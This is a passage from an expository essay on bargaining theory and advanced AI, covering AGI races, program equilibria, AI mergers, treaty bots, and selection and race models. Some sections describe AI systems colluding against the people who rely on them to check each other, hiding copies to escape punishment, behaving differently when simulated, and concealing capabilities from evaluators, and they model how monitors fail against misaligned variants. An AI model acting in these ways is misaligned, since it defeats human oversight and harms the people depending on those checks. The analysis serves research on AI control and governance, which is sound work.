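The argument holds even if rivals have incompatible goals. If only one of them can get what it wants, both should prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a destructive war, provided the enforcer makes the loser accept the result. One exception is rivals who value each other's losses. If A and B each counted a unit lost by the other as half a unit gained, the range of acceptable deals in the original example would shrink from 20 to about 7, and if they counted it as a full unit, to a single point. Pure malice may be rare, but states that care about their rank relative to a rival have a milder form of it. Carlsmith's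 locusts are another exception, similar to the states that enjoy fighting, which Fearon's result excludes.

The people making the deal may also have different interests from the people they represent. Powell describes a leadership that prefers war because victory would help it stay in power, although the country would do better with a settlement. An AI enforcer could keep the peace between such leaders, but it could just as reliably enforce a deal to divide power among themselves at their citizens' expense.

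### What a race to AGI would change

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The essay argues that secrets and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state that expects AI to make its rival unbeatable has the same reason to attack early as B does in the example.

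Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power this much. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, he argues that AGI probably won't let anyone conquer a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Even a near-perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the target country could use decoys or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

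Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it very hard to invade. If AGI leaves this protection in place, the first state to get AGI gains a much smaller military advantage, and other states have less reason to race or to strike first. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread effective propaganda.

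His argument applies mainly to conquest and coercion, and only to countries with nuclear weapons. It does not show that economic competition would stop. A nuclear-armed state, like a state with other defensive advantages, could keep its territory while its share of the world's wealth shrank.

Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, true or not. A false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage could still lead to a preventive attack, so he advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do. The leading state could also reassure its rivals by deliberately leaving its AI facilities open to attack, which would work as a commitment because rivals could punish it for abusing its power. But this would conflict with protecting the facilities, and Mueller notes that in the United States they mostly belong to several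 private companies.

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster AI progress could be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She argues that faster progress could reduce the danger if states can observe it, and that AGI could help governments predict how others will react in a crisis. Brundage replies that fast progress already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that a state could feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Kreps's proposal would mainly reduce the problem of secrecy. On Powell's account, rapid progress could make the commitment problem worse if it shifted power rapidly, even if everyone could see it happening.

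The contributors also differ on whether states could check each other's AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI look so alike, and are so widely used, that effective inspections would reveal too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special hardware or digital watermarks. This would make military power easier to observe but would not stop anyone from using it. Brundage is more hopeful about checking the most advanced systems, because they need many chips and each chip can do only a limited amount of computing. Inspectors could try to account for what most of these chips are doing.

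### Deals made before anyone knows the winner

If AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, the best time to agree on sharing power may be before anyone knows which state will gain it. In the Forethought essay's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. The two countries could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

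The essay assumes that each power values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each power as a guaranteed 100 units, while the agreement gives each of them fifty times as much.

Most of this gain disappears as it becomes clearer who would win. If one power had a 99% chance of winning, the gamble would be worth about 9,120 units to it, and it would give up no more than about 880. By the essay's calculation, both powers would accept an even split only while each one's chance of winning was between roughly 8% and 92%.

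The result depends heavily on the assumption about preferences. For a power that valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the agreement. An AI system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would therefore gain nothing from this deal, unless the deal also avoided a costly fight. Fearon's bargains would still benefit such a system, because their benefit comes from avoiding the costs of war.

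The essay describes similar deals between individuals. Someone afraid of losing everything could give up part of a possible future fortune in space to someone more willing to take risks, in return for a guaranteed minimum. Two people could also agree that one will pay the other if later research supports a particular moral theory, and an AI system would judge the result. This would give more influence to people who particularly care about acting on that theory if it is correct.

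States would still have to enforce their agreement after one of them could profit by breaking it. Forethought considers several ways to do this:

| Arrangement | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth | Both powers grow at matching rates and retaliate against small violations | One may secretly develop a technology that makes retaliation useless |
| Agreements in stages | The powers agree for about 20 years and then renegotiate | The stronger side gets better terms next time, so both may race |
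| Self-binding AI systems | Each power installs a system that punishes its own side for violations | The other side may be unable to check what the system really does |
| Joint enforcer | Both powers build an AI-controlled force that upholds the deal | Leaders may not trust something so unfamiliar and untested |

The essay is more hopeful than not that some combination could work, but remains quite unsure.

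Early agreements could also be unwise. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Many people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. People who signed away future resources before understanding what those resources were worth could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

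Forethought suggests several safeguards. People might have to pass a test of understanding before making such a deal. A court or a future AI system could void agreements that were clearly unwise given what the parties could have known at the time. The law could also stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their future resources, or forbid harmful uses of what they gained, such as building weapons.

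Some of these safeguards would make promises less credible. If a court can release people from bad deals, a party that regrets the outcome has a reason to claim its deal was bad, and the court would have to tell honest mistakes from bad luck. Existing law already lets courts cancel contracts because of duress, serious mistakes or extremely unfair terms, but poor judgement alone is usually not enough. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet, which could prevent many private deals about future wealth. States face a more basic difficulty, because no court can force a great power to keep an agreement after it has become much stronger than the other side.

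## Theory of agreements between AI systems

AI systems may be able to commit to agreements in ways that states and people cannot. They could read each other's programs, merge into a single system, or jointly build another system to carry out or enforce a deal.

### Programs that read each other

Theorists usually start with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A common set of payoffs is:

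| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Promising to cooperate does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

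Suppose instead that each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other before it chooses. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists four works that describe this program, the earliest from 1984.

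The promise is believable because a player can break it only by submitting a different program, which the other player's program would detect. This assumes that the program shown is the one that will play.

The arrangement is also very fragile. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that changing even a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does, would make the programs defect. Two groups that had the same idea but wrote it differently would get 1 each.

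### Programs that tolerate different code

Later designs depend on what the other program will do, regardless of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) was an early attempt to do this with mathematical logic. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe a program that searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proofs are sound.

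The wary program's behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, because each copy has to prove that the other will cooperate, which depends on the other proving the same thing, apparently without end. Critch and his co-authors put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both copies would defect.

Both copies cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. If there were a short proof that both cooperate, each copy would find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true. The copies can prove this conditional themselves. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The result for the wary program uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

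The same reasoning can also produce defection. A more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Against a copy of itself it defects, because the self-fulfilling prediction is now one of defection. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt something like the wary rule. Even programs a few lines long can be hard to predict. Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when the wary program meets the trusting one, and the question remained open until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) resolved it four years later.

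Simulating an opponent can be easier than proving things about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the 5% chance at each level ends the chain after about 20 levels on average. The last program cooperates and the others copy it. An opponent that always defects would get a payoff of 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, so it would do better to cooperate and get 3.

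With three players, a program that simulates both of its opponents sets off nearly two new simulations for every one it runs, and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which limit the depth of the simulations. The method requires that a program cannot tell when it is being simulated. An AI system that could tell might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

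Real AI systems may know much less about each other than these programs do. For example, one might be able to question another without seeing how it works. Duclaux and colleagues modelled such partial knowledge in the prisoner's dilemma. When the programs could learn more about each other, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and more emerged in a simulated population where successful strategies multiplied. Selection can therefore favour cooperation among agents that can learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues see this mainly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could collude against the people relying on them. Others have begun to test language models in games where players see each other's code, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

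### Good and bad equilibria

Programs that read each other can enforce a deal, but this does not determine which deal they enforce. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, which is also what each player gets from mutual defection, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

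Lopsided deals are possible too. The two programs could specify that B always cooperates while A defects 60% of the time, and that each will always defect if the other program has changed. A then averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and B averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. B would get 3 from mutual cooperation, but if it changed its program alone it would get at most 1. AI systems with perfectly reliable commitments could therefore lock in an arrangement that is bad for some of them, or for people who have no program in the game.

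### Merging goals

Agents that merged would no longer need to enforce a deal between them. Wei Dai proposed this in *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing list post that compared AI systems to companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with each other's secrets. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to stop managers and staff from pursuing their own interests.

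AI systems might avoid both kinds of cost by building a third system whose goals are exactly what they have agreed on, then giving it everything they own. Each would need to check the new system only once, during construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than checking what an existing AI is running. He suggested that a whole society of AI systems might merge into a singleton this way.

The new system would maximise a weighted sum of the original goals. If U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome serves A and B, it would choose whatever has the highest expected value of:

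w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B

The two weights add up to 1, and the parties would bargain over them. If each side's weight equaled its chance of winning a conflict, as in Fearon's bargains, a 60% chance for A would give A a weight of 0.6 and the other side 0.4.

These weights can differ from the share of resources each party's goal receives. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and each values every extra ton as much as the last. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged system would make only paperclips, because each ton of metal would add more to the weighted total as paperclips than as staples. If each party instead valued every tenfold increase equally, as in Forethought's example of the United States and China, the system would use 60% of the metal for paperclips. B's decision to merge could therefore depend on how both parties value extra tons as well as on B's weight.

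Dai described a related problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In standard decision theory, a rational agent has one set of beliefs and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Two such agents may be unwilling to merge into a third. Suppose one AI succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other only if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged system that weighted both goals equally would pursue whichever was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

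Two AIs with different goals might both agree to merge into one system that tosses a coin to choose which goal to pursue. But a standard agent never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, so the merged system would have no reason to toss the coin if one goal looked easier. The two AIs could toss it before building the new system, provided the loser accepted the result.

Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 and is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Trying one costs a dollar, which they could use for something else worth 2. If they stayed separate, each would try its own combination, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. Trying either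 one would have an expected value of 1.35, which is less than 2, so the system would try neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

### How control shifts when beliefs differ

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a machine shared by two owners should behave when they have different beliefs. He looked for policies where no change could make one owner better off without making the other worse off, with each owner judging by their own beliefs. Under any such policy, the machine uses each owner's beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that owner. It also updates the weight it gives each owner's interests, multiplying it by the probability that owner had assigned to what the machine then observed.

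Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and something happens that A considered 80% likely and B only 20% likely. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing both by their total of 0.5 gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In general:

new w_A = (w_A × p_A) / (w_A × p_A + w_B × p_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities A and B assigned to the event. A second event of the same kind would bring the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06. If the first event had not happened, B would have been the better predictor, and the weights would have moved to 0.2 and 0.8.

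The owners agree to this because it works like a bet that both expect to win. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, while Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing. A machine with fixed weights could not carry out this bet.

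Over time, this rule could give almost complete control to whichever party predicts better, even if its goals are worse. That resembles competitive selection inside the merged agent, except that both parties agreed to it beforehand. They could guarantee each side a minimum weight, but only by giving up some bets that both wanted to make.

Critch's theorem leaves open how much weight each party starts with. A machine that served only A would satisfy it, although B would never agree to build one. To get better terms, the parties might exaggerate how well they could do without a deal or misreport their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B had seen evidence that A had not, A might want to trade some of its control for that information.

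Even a successful merger between AI systems might be bad for humans. Hanson argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws among themselves as they used with people. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AI systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that does not. Developers who kept their systems under human control could then be at a competitive disadvantage.

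### Joint successors and treaty bots

When agents merge, a joint successor takes over and the original agents no longer need to exist. Agents could instead jointly build a treaty bot, which enforces their agreement and leaves them free to pursue their own goals. Assadi takes this idea from Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman. A treaty bot could apply terms that require judgement and are hard to write into an ordinary contract, but for many treaties it would need to be at least as capable as a person.

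Assadi doubts that rivals could count on building either machine without hidden sabotage. His example is the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which challenged programmers to hide malicious behaviour in code that looked harmless to expert judges. That year's task was to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections that would compare measurements of an object with those of a known warhead and report only whether the two matched. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

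The contest shows that such sabotage is possible, but it doesn't measure how often careful inspectors would miss it. The researcher Lennart Heim told Assadi that the winning trick might not have worked in a programming language designed for mathematically proving programs correct, although the parties could still misunderstand what a correct program would do. The contest also suggests that Dai's single check during construction would be harder than he supposed.

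As a precaution, the less skilled side could design the machine and the more skilled side could inspect it. The more skilled side then has no opportunity to hide anything and has a good chance of finding whatever the other side hid. But the less skilled side may not be able to build a machine good enough to enforce the treaty.

### Networks that are hard to read

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by sharing their code and modifying themselves to keep their promises. Anyone confident of this could reasonably think an evolutionary future very unlikely. Assadi is not convinced, because future systems may resemble today's neural networks, and an AI may understand the learned numbers inside such a network little better than people understand their own brains.

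Two programs can check that they are identical without understanding each other, but this works only for exact copies. The wary program would defect against any network it could not analyse, even a cooperative one. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving what a large network will do may be difficult or impossible. Simulation requires no proof, but it shows only how the network behaves in the simulated situations.

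Merging two networks is difficult because a network may not contain a separate description of its goals that another system could copy. The two networks could instead score each possible outcome, and a joint successor could add up the scores. Each side would still have to verify that the other's scores were honest.

Current research is far from solving these problems. Duclaux and colleagues have written the theory of proof-based programs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This makes the theory more reliable, but the theory applies to very short programs whose rules anyone can read. Getting two copies of the wary program to cooperate on an ordinary computer was still an open problem in 2022, according to Critch and colleagues, though they expected it to be possible. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can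 connect some patterns of activity to recognisable concepts, but a rival could not learn from this what the network will do with those concepts. Before handing over its weapons or wealth, a rival would need assurance about how the network would behave in situations that nobody has tested, and that assurance would have to hold even if the network's developers were trying to deceive the rival.

Assadi allows that future AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, since trusted agents could make more deals. The incentive to be readable would also be a competitive pressure. Simple goals are probably easier to display and merge than complicated ones, so agents with values as complicated as humans' might be at a disadvantage.

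### Copies that escape punishment

Many agreements depend on punishing whoever breaks them. People find it hard to hide from a government because they have bodies, whereas an AI system might break an agreement and continue running as a copy somewhere else. Before a merger, it could hide a copy of itself and some of its resources. Even destroying every copy that took part in a violation might not deter a group of copies that care only about a shared goal.

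The parties could instead deposit the penalty in advance. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums they would lose by breaking it. Assadi thinks deposits could also support peace treaties and other agreements. The parties would still have to detect a violation, but they would not need to catch whoever was responsible. However, a deposit deters cheating only if it is worth more than the cheater would gain. A state about to obtain a decisive strategic advantage could easily afford to lose it. Checks on chips and data centres might limit escape through hidden copies, since the copies need computers to run on.

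### Races to commit first

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, both sides would rather accept any division that gave A between 50 and 70 than fight. Suppose A commits irrevocably to fight unless it gets 69. B's best response is to accept the remaining 31. If B commits first instead, it can demand 49 and leave A with 51.

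Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, perhaps before they have thought carefully or learned what the other side has done. If both make these demands at once, their demands total 118 out of 100 and neither can back down, so they fight a war that both understood and wanted to avoid.

Being able to read each other's programs may make this worse. If A can see that B's program gives in to threats, A has a reason to make them. B could remove that reason by committing never to give in, but only if A saw the commitment before making its own. The rivals might avoid a race to commit first by agreeing on a rule for dividing the prize before either could bind itself. A treaty bot could not replace that agreement, because it would have nothing to enforce until they had settled the terms.

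## Mathematical models of races and selection

Any enforcer will miss some violations. Whether an agreement survives depends on how fast violators grow and how much they lose if caught.

### How complete enforcement must be

Suppose one AI system in a million ignores a limit that the others respect, and grows faster as a result. If s is the difference between the two continuous growth rates per year, the ratio of violators to everyone else grows by a factor of e^(s × t) in t years. Violators therefore make up half of the total after:

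t = ln(1,000,000) / s ≈ 13.8 / s

These rates are illustrative. Violators need 138 years with an advantage of 0.1 a year and less than three with an advantage of 5. In the earlier example, one kind of upload doubles every ten days and the other every nine. Their growth rates differ by about 2.8 a year, so the faster kind would need about five years.

Halving violators' advantage doubles the time they take to become common. Making them rarer at the start helps much less, since a group that starts at one in a billion takes only 50% longer than one that starts at one in a million. To stop selection rather than slow it, enforcement must remove the advantage entirely.

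A different calculation applies to actors who decide in advance whether to cheat. If they care only about the expected result, they hold back when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If a cheater gains 10 and inspectors catch one cheater in five, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter cheating, or 200 if they catch only one in twenty. A penalty can't be larger than what the cheater has to lose, so a big enough gain makes deterrence impossible unless detection is very likely.

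The threat of a penalty does not deter an AI system that cheats without weighing the risk. To stop such a system from spreading, the enforcer has to penalize it often enough to cancel what it gains from cheating.

### Selection among AI variants

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out this condition for a population of AI systems. Aligned variants leave humans a share x of the resources they control, while misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction f of its resources. If every variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, misaligned variants spread whenever:

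f × q < x

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10% of their resources, monitors take half the resources of any misaligned variant they catch, and a variant that kept everything would grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year. Without monitors, misaligned variants have a growth advantage of 0.1 a year, which gives the 138 years above. A 10% chance of detection halves the advantage and doubles the time to 276 years. At 20% the advantage is gone, and at any higher rate the misaligned variants' share shrinks. Even if monitors took everything from the variants they caught, they would need to catch at least 10% of misaligned variants to remove the advantage. If aligned variants left humans a larger share, monitors would have to catch more misaligned variants or take more from each.

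If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. Suppose the chance of detection starts at 40% and falls in proportion to the share of aligned variants. In the example above, misaligned variants then die out if they begin as less than half of the population and take over if they begin as more than half. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

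The paper mainly argues against the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other, a relationship biologists call mutualism. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give up at most what their help is worth to it. If it could produce two thirds of its output alone, it would give humans no more than one third of the resources. In Mohseni's standard example, humans need one third to be as well off as they were before AI, so an AI that could produce more than two thirds alone would leave them worse off. Making the AI more capable does not change this limit, because it raises the AI's output with and without human help by the same proportion. Humans who could still impose heavy costs on the AI might get more. Once they can neither help the AI nor impose such costs, only an AI that cares about them will leave them as well off as before.

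Selection can wear away that care. Mohseni simulated a path from 0 to 1 along which AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Four fifths of the AI population started out highly aligned. When the mix of variants stayed fixed, average human welfare fell below its level before AI at 0.75 on the path. With slow, medium and fast selection among variants, it fell below that level at 0.68, 0.49 and 0.29. The path is invented, so these positions don't correspond to dates. They also depend on the assumption that detection gets harder as AI becomes more capable. When Mohseni held the quality of evaluation constant, the relationship stayed good for longer.

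A further theorem suggests that one well-aligned AI would not be enough. If several AI systems care about humans, each would prefer that the others support them. Systems that give humans less grow faster, so a single insufficiently caring system with some resources eventually pushes the human share down to a level that leaves people no better off than before AI.

These results depend on the assumption that variants which keep more resources multiply faster. Today developers and customers largely decide which AI systems to copy, and Mohseni counts their rejection of a bad system as a sanction. The outcome then depends on whether they can recognise a bad system. In another part of the model, every highly capable AI hides its capability if it loses little by doing so and humans would otherwise halt it. Aligned systems also hide theirs, so evaluations reveal neither capability nor alignment.

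Mohseni also models the decision to halt AI progress. Humans first make a deal with AI, then choose whether to let it become more powerful. If they do, the two sides bargain again on terms that favour the AI. Humans may therefore halt progress that could have benefited both sides, which is another case of the commitment problem. If the AI could bind itself to a future division, humans would halt only when halting was worthwhile.

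In a numerical example, wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the possible second periods when the AI gave no weight to human interests. This rose to 86% at a weight of 0.8, because humans were already getting everything in the first period and had more to lose. The halts disappeared only above a weight of about 0.995. The exact weights depend on how one measures each side's welfare, but the example shows that partial alignment can make agreement harder. A commitment device would have to hold against an AI that might later find a way around it, and its terms would reflect each side's power when they made it. Mohseni concludes that humans should build it while they can still halt.

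### Races in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so when e is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

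Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger in this model increases with more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When the teams know all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. When enmity is as high as 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that know none of the capabilities can't tell whether the race is close, so they have less reason to take such risks.

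The pattern has exceptions. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, but 42% when each also knows the other's.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) attributes the harm from public knowledge of teams' relative positions to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. When luck also affects who wins, teams gain less by cutting safety. Teams that learn they are far apart then compete less, and this often outweighs the extra risk from teams that learn they are close. In the paper's model, the race is more dangerous when the losers' AI systems can also cause disasters, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

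In both models, the teams choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, the only stable outcome is "pacing", in which the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

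Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race and by 10% if they keep pace with safety research. If the risk from racing is constant, keeping pace is more profitable for both only when that risk exceeds about 10% a year. The firms in this model count only their own losses, so they tolerate far more risk than the public probably would.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint easier when they know about their rivals' progress. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about unreleased AI systems is important. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result for a single contest, where learning that a rival is close may cause panic. In a continuing contest, verification can hold both sides back because each can see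 a violation and respond to it.

### Regulation and voluntary commitments

Competitors may also copy whatever has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, models teams that repeatedly choose whether to follow safety precautions. Precautions cost money and slow a team down, but ignoring them risks a disaster, which in the basic model harms only the team that took the risk. Successful strategies spread through the population.

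Suppose that ignoring precautions makes a team 50% faster, and that the final prize dwarfs all other costs and benefits. Two safe teams that share the prize each earn 1 per round on average. Two unsafe teams each earn 1.5 × (1 − r), where r is the chance of disaster. If an unsafe team races a safe one, the unsafe team earns 3 × (1 − r) and the safe team earns nothing. When r is above 33%, teams are better off if they all take precautions than if none do. But in a population split evenly between the two strategies, safe teams average 0.5 and unsafe teams average 2.25 × (1 − r), so safe behaviour spreads only if r is above 78%.

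When the risk is between those figures, selection favours behaviour that leaves all the teams worse off. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a survey of the field, identifies this range as the one that requires regulation. Below 33%, the same regulation would slow development that benefits the teams, so a regulator who doesn't know the risk could make things worse.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting pairs of teams promise to act safely and accept punishment if they break the promise. Teams that gain from going faster can decline to sign. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the results, such promises produce high levels of the most beneficial behaviour across all the conditions in the model.

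The result assumes that someone will punish violators, which is the hard part for rival states to arrange. It also probably depends on who bears the risk. If a disaster harmed outsiders, teams might decline to sign an agreement even when society needed them to.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines how people behave in such races. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk mattered less. These patterns come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, but they suggest that one violation can lead to others even among people who are not especially reckless.

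### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, but prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Stopping the race in a stag hunt requires trust, or verification good enough to replace it. Stopping it in a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties or rewards that change the payoffs.

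Defenders of racing usually describe something like a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if China holds back, the United States gains by pressing ahead, and if China races, falling behind would be disastrous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military and economic advantage, and that the free world's survival was at stake. The same year, a commission advising the United States Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Some defenders add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so going slower would not make AI much safer.

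Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from these payoffs and change them in three steps:

| | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing makes catastrophes more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

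The first change makes racing more harmful but leaves a prisoner's dilemma. The second removes the gain from racing alone, which produces a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres, and that a small lead might not be enough for domination.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to show only the order of preferences, but their sizes determine how much each side must trust its rival. With the final payoffs, holding back is better as long as the rival has less than a two-thirds chance of racing. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, that chance would have to be below one third. The last step is also open to challenge, because it counts benefits from cooperation that rivals could obtain only if they could verify and enforce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that few concrete proposals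 for enforcement exist. They add that racing may convince a hesitant rival that it has to race too.

Some people who think the race is a prisoner's dilemma see this as a tragedy rather than a reason to race. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, partly because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, compares AI with overfishing. A country that overfishes eventually runs out of fish, so cheating becomes less rewarding, whereas a lead in AI may grow. But the post concedes that if racing makes a country likely to lose control of its own AI, the game becomes more like a stag hunt.

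*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines both views in one model. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. Two coauthors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

A simplified version shows how the type of game can change. Let victory be worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. A state that races alone is sure to beat its rival, and two states that make the same choice have equal chances. Each racing state adds a separate 15% risk of catastrophe. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.5. If the rival races, racing is worth about 0.36 − 0.28C and pausing is worth −0.15C. This gives three cases:

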